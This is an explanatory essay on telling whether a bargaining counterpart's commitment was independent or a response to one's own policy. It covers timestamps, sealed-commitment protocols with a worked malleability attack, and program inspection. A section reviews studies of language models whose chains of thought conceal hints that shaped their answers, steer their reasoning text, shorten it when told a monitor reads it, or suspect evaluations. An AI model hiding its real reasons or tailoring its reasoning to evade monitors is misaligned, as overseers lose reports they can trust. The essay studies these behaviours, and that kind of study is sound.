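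The log also excludes some honest parties. Founders who wrote their charter a century ago had no slot to use, and a company in another country may never have heard of yours. If you give way only to commitments in the log, you will refuse some independent ones and lose 2 units each time.

### When the text became binding

A document's date can differ from the date of the commitment it records. If directors have a charter stamped in January but sign it in April, after studying you, the stamp accurately dates the text but doesn't show when they committed. Paperwork can also come after the decision. A compensation expert told Lie that companies sometimes promised an executive options, for example in an employment agreement, and formally granted them only later.

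You need to date the act after which the maker could no longer easily change its mind. Schelling's house buyer reaches that point when he signs the bet with the third party, not when he thinks of it. If the directors could have repealed their charter at a meeting in March, when they already knew about you, leaving it in place was a decision, and you should ask why they made it. Directors could also adopt a charter in January, repeal it in February and readopt it in April, then truthfully show you the January minutes although the current charter dates from April.

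One way to close the gap is to make stamping the binding act. Haber and Stornetta give the example of a telephone switch that requires linking information from the previous call before it will connect the next one. The stamp is then part of the call, so the two must happen at the same time. Similarly, a charter could provide that neither it nor any repeal has force until entered in the log. A court, or whoever enforces the charter, would have to respect that provision, since otherwise the directors could bind themselves by other means.

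### Early commitments that relied on a prediction

Knowing exactly when a counterpart bound itself doesn't rule out that it had predicted your policy. If your past dealings are on public record, the date c in the three cases above is the day the first evidence of how you behave became available, not the day of your first contact or even of your announcement. If the counterpart was counting on people in general to give way, there may be no such day, and its commitment comes after your policy in logical time, however early its calendar date.

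How much a date helps therefore depends on which disguises are common. In the earlier example of a hundred counterparts, ten were independently bound to 8, thirty were opportunists in disguise and sixty split evenly. Suppose twelve of the opportunists rely on backdating and the other eighteen on predictions or delegates, which true dates don't expose. If you insist on a sound date, the twelve no longer have a reason to commit, so they split evenly. That leaves 28 counterparts that look independent, of which ten are, so the chance of independence rises from 25% to 36%. Giving way to all 28 earns you 416 units instead of 380, but refusing everyone who demands 8 would still earn 450, because eighteen opportunists remain and giving way earns more only when there are fewer than seven. If only five of the ten independent counterparts can prove their dates, the chance that a counterpart with a sound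 date is independent falls to 5 in 23, or 22%, which is lower than before you asked for dates.

Some evidence suggests that people give weight to who moved first even when they don't know what the first mover did. In standard game theory, the order of unobserved moves doesn't matter, because a player who can't see an earlier move is in the same position as one who moves at the same time. Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and “Weak Link” Coordination Games*, varied the order of unobserved moves in two games. Order affected behaviour in both, "but not substantially." They explain the effect as "virtual observability", meaning that people treat an earlier move somewhat as though they had seen it.

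The evidence from their weak-link game is now doubtful. In that game, three players each choose an effort level from 1 to 7. They do best when all three choose 7, but a player who chooses a high level loses money if another chooses a low one. Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, repeated the experiment in Shanghai. When the same three people played together for ten rounds, choices were about one level higher if they moved in order. When Li reshuffled the groups each round, the effect disappeared, and average choices fell to about 1.2 by the end. Li concluded that the first mover in the fixed groups had been leading by example, since the others saw each round's results before the next. The reshuffled session had only nine participants, but a simpler game with 42 also showed no effect.

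The closest parallel to a commitment race is a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, describe a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which players who moved in sequence, without seeing each other's moves, tended to settle on the outcome that the first mover preferred, while players who moved simultaneously did not. In Capra and colleagues' own experiments, order had no effect in a game of trust. In the Traveler's Dilemma, where two players each claim a sum and the lower claimant earns a bonus at the other's expense, 37% of first movers made the lowest possible claim, compared with 15% of second movers. The theory had predicted that first movers would claim the most.

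People may therefore give in to a counterpart with a certified early date simply because it committed first, even if they would have refused the same demand without a date. A counterpart that expects this has a reason to commit early and get a timestamp. Its commitment is then a response to how it expects them to behave, no matter how reliable the date is.

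## Arranging for both sides to commit in ignorance

Two parties that expect to deal with each other can remove this reason to hurry by committing in a single exchange where neither sees the other's demand until both are committed.

### The sealed exchange

Suppose you and the counterpart agree that each of you will name a demand. If the two demands add up to 10 units or less, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise nobody gets anything. You then take three steps:

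1. Each of you writes down your demand, your name and a long random string, and computes the hash of the text. The hash is your seal.
2. Each of you publishes your seal. Neither opens anything until both seals are public.
3. Each of you publishes the text behind your seal, and the other side checks that it produces the same hash.

For this to work, a seal must be hiding, so that nobody can learn the demand from it. It must also be binding, so that its maker can't later open it as a different demand, and non-malleable, so that nobody else can turn it into a seal on a related demand of their own.

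Non-malleability does not follow from hiding. Dwork and Naor's *Non-Malleability* describes a coin toss in which Alice and then Bob each send a judge an encrypted bit, a 0 or a 1. The judge decrypts the bits and announces 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Bob can't read Alice's bit, but he can force a 0 if he can turn her encryption into another encryption of the same bit, or a 1 if he can turn it into an encryption of the opposite bit. With one well-known encryption system that hides bits securely by the standard definition, he can easily do both.

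*Non-Malleable Cryptography*, by Dolev, Dwork and Naor, names and defines the missing requirement. A scheme is non-malleable if seeing a seal on x doesn't help anyone make a different seal on a value y that has a chosen relation to x, such as y = 10 − x. The relation can be any that a computer can check in a reasonable time. This definition doesn't rule out exact copies. In an example from *Mutually Independent Commitments*, by Liskov, Lysyanskaya and colleagues, a seller seals the lowest price she will take and the buyer submits a copy of her seal as his highest bid, so she always sells at her lowest price. Copies are easy to spot, and including the sealer's name in the sealed text also exposes them.

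### Demanding "10 minus yours"

Subtler attacks leave no visible trace. A common scheme, due to Torben Pedersen, uses two public numbers, g and h, and multiplication in which one keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime p. To seal a demand a, you choose a random number r and publish

C = g^r h^a.

The random r hides a. The seal is binding as long as nobody knows which power of g equals h. The counterpart can't read a, but it can choose its own random number s and publish

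D = h^10 g^s / C = g^(s−r) h^(10−a).

Suppose you seal a demand a by publishing g^a × h^r mod p, where r is a random number. Without knowing a, the counterpart can pick its own random number s and divide g^10 × h^s by your seal, mod p, which gives a valid seal on 10 − a. When you open your seal by publishing a and r, the counterpart works out 10 − a and s − r and opens its own. For example, let p = 23, g = 4 and h = 9. If you demand 7 with r = 3, your seal is 13. The counterpart picks s = 6 and publishes 12. After you open, it announces a demand of 3 with random number 3, which passes the check because 4^3 × 9^3 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. You can't tell from the 12 that the counterpart derived it from your seal.

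If you cautiously ask for 4 to avoid a clash, the counterpart gets 6 without risk, and its 6 looks like a demand made in ignorance. If you know that it fits its demand to yours, you can seal 9 and leave it with 1. You can't retaliate this way in an auction. Liskov and colleagues' memo *Mutually Independent Commitment* describes a bidder who turns a rival's sealed bid into a bid of one cent more, and so wins at the lowest possible price.

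A standard hash function with a fixed layout for the text has no such algebraic structure to exploit. Liskov and colleagues also give a remedy that works even with malleable seals, which is to open them in the reverse order. You seal first and the counterpart seals second, then the counterpart opens first and you open second. You can't have used its seal, because you made yours first. The counterpart can't benefit from yours, because it has to open its own before it learns a or r.

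Reversing the order guarantees that the demands are independent only once both sides have opened them. To make the demands independent from the moment they are sealed, Liskov and colleagues have the first party use a much stronger seal than the second. Breaking the second party's seal by brute force then takes far less work than learning anything from the first party's. If the second party could relate its demand to the first's, breaking the weaker seal would reveal something about the first demand with less work than the stronger seal is meant to require.

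### A dark room with blackboards

The sealed exchange imitates simultaneous broadcast, which Chor, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced and formally defined in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Achieving Simultaneity in the Presence of Faults* (1985). They ask the reader to imagine people in a room, each with a blackboard that nobody else can write on. The light is off for an hour and then on for an hour. Everyone writes in the dark and reads all the boards when the light comes on. Anything written with the light on doesn't count.

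Let H be everything public before the current round, and m your message in this round. On an ordinary broadcast network, a cheating party can read your message before sending its own, so its message can be any function A(H, m). In the dark room, its message can only be A(H). A real protocol achieves simultaneous broadcast if anything cheating parties can bring about in it could also be brought about by cheating parties in the dark room, up to differences too small for any efficient test to detect.

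Sealing and then opening does not achieve this, as Chor and colleagues point out, because a cheat can wait until everyone else has opened and then decide whether to open. Suppose several people toss a coin by each sealing one bit, and the result is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. An unopened seal counts as 0. A cheat who always seals a 1 and opens last can get either result by choosing whether to open. In bargaining, a counterpart that sealed 8 and then sees that you asked for 5 will get nothing if it opens, so it may claim to have lost its random string and propose starting again.

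For larger groups, Chor and colleagues solve this with verifiable secret sharing. Each participant splits its message into pieces and gives one to each of the others, who can check that their pieces are genuine without learning the message. If the participant later refuses to reveal the message, enough of the others can combine their pieces to recover it. This requires an honest majority, so it doesn't work for two bargainers when either might cheat.

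Two parties can instead agree on a large penalty for not opening, as in the memo's auction. They can also use the seal from Boneh and Naor's *Timed Commitments*, which the receiver can force open with enough computing effort, without its maker's help. *Universally Composable Simultaneous Broadcast against a Dishonest Majority and Applications* (Arapinis, Kocsis and colleagues, 2023) builds a full simultaneous broadcast on a related idea. Everyone encrypts messages so that anyone can read them some time after the broadcast period ends, and the scheme stays secure even if all but one of the participants cheat. Its security assumes a limit on how much each party can compute per round, so a party with a far faster computer than expected might read your demand early.

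### Clean rooms

Sealing a demand doesn't prove what its maker knew when choosing it. Software companies face a similar problem, because copyright law forbids copying a rival's code but not writing similar code independently. A company that wants a compatible product must therefore be able to prove what its programmers saw. In the clean-room method, one team studies the rival's product and writes a specification of what it does, leaving out the code. Another team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from the specification. Both teams keep dated records of everything that passes between them.

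In NEC v. Intel, the best-known early case, Intel accused NEC of copying the microcode, or low-level processor instructions, from Intel's 8086 and 8088 chips. According to Tech Monitor, key testimony concerned an engineer who wrote his own version using the appropriate hardware but without access to either company's microcode. NEC argued that the result was very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. Smarter MSP, an industry blog, reports that the court treated this clean-room code as "persuasive evidence" that NEC had not infringed.

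The engineer's work was a counterfactual test. If someone who never saw Intel's code writes much the same thing, the hardware explains the similarity, and NEC might have written its code without copying. The result didn't rest on this test alone. *Intel Loses Its Copyright Battle Over Chip Codes* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reports that the judge also held that Intel had forfeited its copyrights by letting copies circulate without a copyright notice.

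A party that wants to prove its commitment was independent could similarly use two teams. One team knows about you, while the other, which sets the demand, knows only the company's costs, needs and legal duties and logs every document it receives. Alternatively, you could later give an outside team the same file on the counterpart's needs and tell it that its opponent never gives way. If that team also demands 8, that suggests the needs explain the demand.

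Both versions have weak points. The managers choose who goes into the room and what goes into the file, so they could easily slip "take a firm line" into either. They could also run ten rooms and keep the one that produced 8, so the log has to cover every room. An outside team that guesses the purpose may give the answer its client wants. People in a clean room also still know how people in general respond to ultimatums.

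### What the counterpart can still predict

In the dark room, the counterpart's message is A(H), and H includes your public record. Suppose your order book is public, and you ask for 5 when it is full and 3 when it isn't. A counterpart that has noticed this can seal 5 when the book is full and 7 when it isn't. The demands will then always add up to 10, as if it had tampered with your seal, even though the exchange was flawless.

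*Simultaneous Broadcast Revisited* (Hevia and Micciancio, 2006) compares three definitions of independence for simultaneous broadcast. The 1985 definition requires only that cheats have no more influence than they would if everyone chose a value without seeing the others' values. Two later definitions require, in different ways, that the announced values be statistically independent. The paper shows that no protocol can meet the later definitions if the parties' values were already correlated before the protocol began. The 1985 definition can be met for any inputs because it allows this prior correlation.

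A properly sealed demand can still be a response to your policy. If you were known to give way to sealed demands, on the grounds that nobody could have copied you, a counterpart would seal a demand for 8 without seeing yours.

Ignorance does not make the demands compatible either. Suppose each side can seal a demand for 2, 5 or 8 units. If both always seal 5, neither gains by changing. The same is true if each side seals 8 three times in four and 2 otherwise. Against such an opponent, sealing 2 always gets 2, sealing 8 gets 8 a quarter of the time, which also averages 2, and sealing 5 averages only 1.25. In this second pattern, both sides seal 8 in 56% of meetings and get nothing, and each averages 2 units instead of 5.

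### Commitments that come back

The boomerang protocol deals with clashing commitments by giving the parties time to withdraw them. It requires everyone to make commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that records when each one was published. A party can revoke its commitment until a fixed time after publication, when it becomes final.

Suppose each commitment freezes one minute after it is published. You publish a demand for 8 at 0:01, and the counterpart, which hasn't seen it, publishes its own demand for 8 at 0:02. Before the freeze, each of you submits a hash of your final decision to keep the commitment or withdraw it. The counterpart's commitment freezes a second after yours, so its decision may depend on yours. It submits "withdraw if the other demand stands", and you submit "keep". After the freeze, you both reveal your decisions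 and the counterpart's demand lapses. You get 8 and it gets 2, whereas two ordinary commitments would have left you both with 0.

Hasty commitments are often poor, so a further rule allows improvements. In the proposal's game of Chicken, the first driver to commit gains 10, the other loses 20 by swerving, and each loses 100 if they crash. During the delay, the second driver thinks of a better outcome: both could stop, with him publicly admitting that she is braver and paying her 1, which would leave her with 11 and him with −1. She will withdraw only if she can be sure that he will go through with it, so he may give her permission to make her decision depend on his new commitment, even though it freezes after hers.

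Each of these steps could start a race of its own, and the rules try to prevent that:

- If parties could end the tentative period early, they would race to do so, and so the period has a fixed length.
- Submitting the hash at once would hint that you intend to keep your commitment, so there may need to be a minimum wait before anyone can submit one.
- The first driver could turn down each improvement in the hope of a better one until time ran out. The suggested fix is a cut-off for new offers and a short wait before anyone can reject them.

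The ban on depending on later commitments also matters because, without it, committing first is generally an advantage, as Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) find in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* In one of their examples, a British prime minister commits first to a pre-emptive nuclear attack unless Britain's enemies commit not to retaliate. The enemies then do best to comply. Under the boomerang rules, an early commitment couldn't include that condition without the later party's permission.

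Other loopholes remain. The counterpart could keep its demand for 8 even though it came second, hoping to scare you into withdrawing or to build a reputation for ruthlessness. It could also announce its final decision publicly and pay a trusted agent to add the random string and submit the hash. The rule that anyone who learns a decision early can cancel it would then fail, because only the agent could prove what the hash contained. Parties can also still commit outside the system. The proposal's inventor considers this the hardest problem and suggests setting up the system before anyone knows whom it will favour.

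The protocol's larger drawback for the conditional rule is that it orders your opponents' commitments without establishing why they made them. A counterpart that studied you and published first keeps its 8. Drawing lots for the order of freezing would end the race to publish, and if both sides demanded 8, each would average 5. But suppose you demand 5 and the counterpart demands 8. If its demand freezes first, it gets 8 and you get 2. If yours does, you each get 5. The counterpart averages 6.5 and you average 3.5, so the larger demand still has the advantage unless you are prepared to refuse it. Under the conditional rule, whether you refuse depends on why the counterpart chose 8.

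## Finding out why from stated reasons and records of reasoning

The counterpart will usually tell you why it chose 8. It might say that its lenders insist on it, or that its founders believed in large shares. An explanation is easy to give whether or not it is true, so on its own it is almost no evidence. A record of how the counterpart reached its decision might be better evidence, such as the minutes of directors' meetings, the directors' messages to each other or, if an AI system made the decision, the text the system wrote while choosing.

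### What a record would have to show

To establish that a commitment was independent, a record has to meet four requirements:

- It is complete, so that nothing relevant to the decision happened outside it.
- The counterpart wrote it while it was deciding.
- The reasoning in it produced the decision.
- No prediction of how you, or people who reason as you do, would respond affected the demand.

The time of writing is the easiest to establish, because the counterpart can have each day's minutes hashed and timestamped. Completeness is harder, because a daily log can show that an entry is missing but not that a conversation went unrecorded. Suppose two directors settle on a demand of 8 over dinner, and the board discusses it the next morning. The minutes of that meeting may be accurate and correctly dated, but the demand would have been 8 whatever anybody said there.

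You can look for signs that the recorded reasons didn't produce the decision. If the minutes give a loan condition as the reason for demanding 8, the loan should require 8 and not 6, and the company should ask for less in ventures the loan doesn't cover. If the recorded reasons would support 6 as well as 8, something else explains why the company demanded 8.

The last requirement is the hardest because it concerns something that did not happen. Minutes that never mention you show that the directors didn't use a prediction only if they would have written one down, and many people wouldn't. A director who has negotiated for twenty years may propose 8 because it feels right, and it may feel right because people have usually accepted it. The secretary writes "8, as usual". The director's expectation that people will give way shaped the demand, but he never stated it and might sincerely deny it.

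An honest record would normally mention you, since directors preparing for a negotiation discuss the other side. Under the counterfactual definition, their prediction of your response undermines independence only if a different prediction would have changed their demand. Suppose the minutes show the directors asking what they will do if you refuse, and concluding that the loan forces them to demand 8 even if they end up with nothing. Those minutes are better evidence of independence than minutes that never mention you, provided the directors weren't writing them for you to read.

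### What happens once people judge the records

If you give way to counterparts whose minutes don't mention you, directors will learn to leave you out of the minutes. They can talk by telephone, have a lawyer edit the draft or make up their minds before the meeting. Independent counterparts will do the same, because a harmless remark such as "they'll probably accept" could lose them 8 units. Eventually nobody's minutes will mention you. In the earlier example with ten independent counterparts and thirty disguised ones, minutes that don't mention you then leave the chance of independence at 25%, the same as before you asked.

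Rewarding a different kind of record only changes what people write. If you look for minutes showing that people considered your refusal, they will soon add a paragraph about it to every set of minutes and hold the discussion that decides the matter where you aren't looking.

Records that a party made before it expected anyone to judge them avoid this problem, but they exist only for old commitments. For newer ones, an outsider could choose which files to read, including files on other partners and on deals that failed. A counterpart that wants to hide its reasoning would then have to keep up the pretence in all its correspondence, which is more work than editing one set of minutes.

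Judging a counterpart by its records makes some of those records less reliable than others. The counterpart has little reason to forge a memo showing that it chose 8 because you always fold, so if you find one, you can usually believe it. Records can therefore prove that a commitment was responsive much more easily than they can prove that it was independent.

### Chain of thought

AI systems are the closest existing case of a decision-maker whose reasoning others can read. A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working on a problem, before it gives its answer, and its operator can store all of it. Researchers can run the same model on the same question thousands of times with small changes, which nobody can do with a board of directors. This lets them measure how often the chain of thought leaves out something that affected the answer.

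Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways a model's written reasoning can mislead. The model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. It may need the extra computation that goes with writing, while the words don't reflect that computation. Or it may encode its real reasoning in word choices that a reader wouldn't notice. Each requires a different test.

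The usual test for justification after the fact uses hints. The best-known version is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated its design with more models:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
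3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges that the model relied on the hint.

The percentage that pass the last step is the disclosure rate. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found a rate of 25% for the Anthropic model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The chains that concealed the hint were longer on average than those that disclosed it, so a long, careful-looking record is no reassurance. Chen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for answers that the hints made easy to find. The models came to use the hints more, but disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

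Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the average disclosure rate was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates are rough. A second way of scoring the same answers raised the average to 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the model had changed or the judge was more lenient.

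Disclosure also varied with the kind of hint. Models disclosed a hint from supposedly stolen answers 79.4% of the time, but a hint indicating that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A prediction that you will give way is a helpful hint for the counterpart, so if bargaining systems behave like DeepSeek-R1 did in that experiment, their records would tend to omit it.

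To see what such rates would mean for the conditional rule, suppose that all forty counterparts that look independent are AI systems whose reasoning you can read. The ten independent ones never mention relying on your policy. The thirty disguised ones disclose that reliance at one of the measured rates, and you give way to any counterpart that doesn't disclose it.

| Disclosure rate | Where the rate comes from | Disguised counterparts with a clean record | Chance that a clean record belongs to an independent counterpart |
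|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Upper limit for models rewarded for using hints | 29.4 | 25% |
| 25% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.5 | 31% |
| 69.7% | Average of Young's 12 models | 9.1 | 52% |
| 89.9% | The best of Young's 12 models | 3.0 | 77% |

Accepting an independent commitment gains you 2 units and accepting a disguised one loses you 3, so accepting beats refusing everyone only if the chance that the commitment is independent is above 60%. That requires a disclosure rate of about 78%. The models in these tests had no particular reason to hide the hints, but a counterpart that gains 3 units from a clean record has a reason to hide its motives.

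### Reasons given to the user

The gap is wider between the chain of thought and the reply. Young searched both for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword search is cruder than the main test, but it is unlikely to account for a difference this large. If you receive only the counterpart's letter explaining its demand, you may be missing the part of the record most likely to mention you.

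Models also justify answers after the fact when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary test questions. For example, a model might say yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. If it supports the two answers with different kinds of argument, at least one argument was probably not the real reason. Models that write long chains of thought did better, but were still not entirely faithful.

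You can use the same method on a counterpart that explains itself often. If it tells one partner it must have 8 because the venture is risky, and tells another it must have 8 because the venture is safe, risk isn't the reason.

### When the reasoning is necessary

Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue more hopefully that a chain of thought is a reliable record when the task is hard enough to require one, because a model can't justify an answer after the fact if it had to write out its reasoning to reach that answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) test this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*.

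In one of their tasks, a model had to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. They deleted one fact at a time and compared how often the model was right with and without it, sampling up to thousands of chains of reasoning for each case. They counted only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without any written reasoning. In the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex contributed to at least 19% of the correct answers and an entry about the thyroid drug thyroxine to at least 24%, but the chains almost never gave either as a reason.

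The facts could have affected the answer after the written reasoning was finished. Bürger and colleagues tested this by taking chains of reasoning written without the fact and inserting it only after the model had settled on an answer. The late insertion produced about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, which the fact changed without being given there as a reason.

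The experiments used models of at most 31 billion parameters and harmless tasks, so they don't show how often larger systems would do this in a negotiation. Bürger and colleagues expect the written reasoning to become reliable again when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the factor in question, as in the experiments by Emmons and colleagues, where monitoring worked almost perfectly. If they are right, a clean record is fairly good evidence that the counterpart didn't simulate your decision in detail. It is much weaker evidence that the counterpart didn't rely on a simple belief such as "people usually fold", which is enough to make a commitment responsive.

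### What developers reported in 2026

The companies that build the most capable models have recently warned that the record of reasoning is becoming less informative. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that a reader can infer less from its chain of thought about what the model did and why. Astra writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often writes none. It can also do much more without writing any reasoning.

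Longer chains closed most of the gap. In two tests, the experimenters changed the model's input in a way that shifted its answers, while the chain of thought offered an "independent-looking rationale". In one of those tests, on health questions, Astra's final replies mentioned the inserted information more often than Sol's did. Young's models showed the reverse pattern, so a verifier should ask for both the reasoning and the reply.

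OpenAI also measured how well its models follow instructions about their reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

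A counterpart that can do this can write whatever deliberation you want to see, as long as the decision is easy enough for it to make without writing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires inside unrelated text, but deciding to demand 8 from someone who always gives way takes almost no reasoning. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning led it to shorten the text disproportionately, so a model can have an incentive to produce a clean record without being told to hide anything.

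OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That makes Astra less worrying to work with but doesn't make its records better proof of a motive, because a counterpart in a negotiation may well instruct its system to leave you out of them.

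Other developers' reports are milder. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models but still legible and informative. It found that the model had no more control over its reasoning text than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after accounting for chain length. Anthropic reported slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier version. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's report on another model, objects that reading the chain misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. It adds that the AI systems judging the model come largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

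A model's chain of thought can become less revealing without anyone intending it. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising certain content in a chain of thought may teach the model to omit that content and behave as before. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other possible causes, such as reasoning accidentally leaking into the material that developers grade, or training on final answers also changing the reasoning because the same model writes both. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet the model's control over its reasoning grew during training.

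Outsiders also have trouble checking any of this because companies often withhold raw chains of thought, either to keep rivals from training models on them or because the chains contain dangerous information. Davies and Bearman propose that developers give qualified third parties the unsummarised text, along with enough detail about the model's design to show whether it does its complex reasoning elsewhere. Without that detail, the third parties couldn't tell whether the text contains all of the reasoning.

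### Changing the input instead

In the hint and diagnosis experiments, the researchers knew that the text had left something out only because they changed the input and saw the answer change. You could do the same with a counterpart whose decision can be repeated. You would replace the file that describes you as soft with one that describes you as firm and see whether the counterpart still demands 8, rather than check whether its reasoning mentions you.

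Suppose an AI system makes the decision 100 times with each file. Let p₁ be the proportion of runs that end in a demand for 8 when the file says you give way, and p₀ the proportion when it says you refuse. Bürger and colleagues use a measure from epidemiology, which gives the smallest fraction of the demands for 8 that must have depended on the file:

R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁.

If the system makes a demand of 8 in 80 runs with the soft file and in 50 runs with the firm one, R is (80 − 50)/80, or 37.5%. At least 30 of the 80 demands therefore depended on your reputation for giving way. If the recorded reasoning mentions that reputation in only 3 of the 80 runs, its influence appears in the record for at most a tenth of the demands that depended on it.

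The calculation assumes that the system demands 8 for reasons unrelated to your reputation no more often with the soft file than with the firm one. Repeated trials also show only how the system tends to decide, so they don't identify which 30 demands depended on the file. The demand you received might be one of the other 50, and you can't tell by reading its chain of thought, because most of the chains that depended on the file look the same as those that didn't.

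Equal proportions don't quite prove independence either, because the soft file might push some runs towards 8 and others away from it, leaving the total unchanged. This can't happen if the system demands 8 in every run with either file, as you would expect from a counterpart whose statutes allow nothing else.

Changing the file also doesn't remove what the system learned earlier about how people in general respond. A system that recognises the exercise as a test might demand 8 from everybody until the test is over. OpenAI found written signs that Astra suspected an evaluation in 9.6% of simulated office tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. A text search misses any suspicions that the model didn't write down.

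People, such as a board of directors, can't forget a decision and make it again. The closest substitute is to give an outside team the same file with a different description of you. If software made the decision, you need the program that made it to repeat the decision.

Reading the record still helps you choose which inputs to change. If the reasoning refers to a loan condition, you can remove the condition and see whether the demand falls. If the demand stays at 8, the loan condition was not the real reason for it.

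### Which records deserve weight

The strongest evidence of independence is a record that a third party timestamped as the counterpart wrote it, that begins before the counterpart had heard of you, and that nobody expected to show to a bargaining partner. It should include the awkward parts, such as a discussion of what to do if the other side refuses. The stated reason should match facts that the counterpart can't easily arrange, such as a lender's contract and a history of deals lost by insisting on 8. For an AI system, the equivalent is the raw chain of thought together with trials in which the demand stays the same however you and people like you are described. A record that shows the counterpart relying on you to give way is strong evidence against independence.

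Minutes are weak evidence of independence if the people who wrote them knew you would read them, even if the minutes are complete and properly dated. A raw chain of thought that doesn't mention you is also weak evidence, unless tests have shown that the same system usually discloses such influences under similar incentives. A weak record can still help if it contains a reason you can check, because you can then investigate that reason instead of relying on the fact that the record doesn't mention you.

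Some records are no evidence that a counterpart made its commitment independently of your policy, because a counterpart that had studied you could produce them as easily as one that had never heard of you. These include a letter setting out its reasons, a summary it wrote of its own reasoning, minutes written months after the decision, and a transcript it picked from several. They also include a chain of thought, however recent its timestamp, from a system whose owner told it not to mention you.

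## Finding out why by inspecting code

A board of directors may choose 8 because you give way and never mention you in its minutes. There are fewer places to look for such a reason in a program, because whatever influenced its choice must be in its code or in the files it read. Anyone who has both can change one file and run the program again to see whether its choice changes.

### Games between programs

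Game theorists study this situation as a program game, in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then outputs an action. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

The usual illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Players who can't see each other's plans therefore both defect. Suppose instead that each submits the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Both programs cooperate, and if either player had submitted a different program, the other's would have defected.

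*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) summarises a much more general result that Tennenholtz proved. Programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by acting separately, provided that each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. But his proof relies on comparing the programs' text, so the equilibria are fragile. If two programmers write slightly different versions of the same cooperative program, the programs defect against each other.

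Programs suit the conditional rule because a program's code determines its whole policy, including what it would have demanded of somebody firmer. A human counterpart shows you only the demand they made of you.

### The altered-policy test

The program to inspect is the one that chose the commitment, which I will call the chooser. It reads your policy and everything else that bears on the decision (the s of the earlier formulas) and outputs the demand to which the counterpart binds itself. The test runs the chooser on your actual policy and on several altered ones:

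```
inspect(chooser, s, my_policy):
    demand = chooser(my_policy, s)
    for p in [always_give_way, never_give_way, accept_up_to_6]:
        if chooser(p, s) is not equal to demand:
            return "responsive"
    return "no dependence found"
```

my_policy(demand):
    if demand is 5 or less: accept
    if inspect(chooser, s, my_policy) is "responsive": refuse
    otherwise: accept
```

Here are two choosers that a counterpart in the running example might use:

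```
old_charter(policy, s):
    return 8

opportunist(policy, s):
    if policy(8) is accept: return 8
    otherwise: return 5
```

If you give way, both demand 8 and you can't tell them apart. The altered policies separate them.

| Policy that the chooser reads | Old charter demands | Opportunist demands |
|---|---|---|
| Always give way | 8 | 8 |
| Never give way | 8 | 5 |
| Accept up to 6 | 8 | 5 |

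The table also shows how much of a demand is independent of your policy, which the graded version of the rule needs. If a counterpart demands 8 units and its statutes require at least 6, its chooser will still demand 6 from someone who never gives way, so 6 of the 8 units did not depend on your policy.

The test's result can depend on which altered policies it uses. Suppose a chooser demands 8 of both the softest and the firmest parties, but 5 of any party that accepts demands up to 6 and refuses higher ones. It would pass a test that used only the two extremes. Testing more policies would detect more choosers of this kind, but no finite list would detect all of them.

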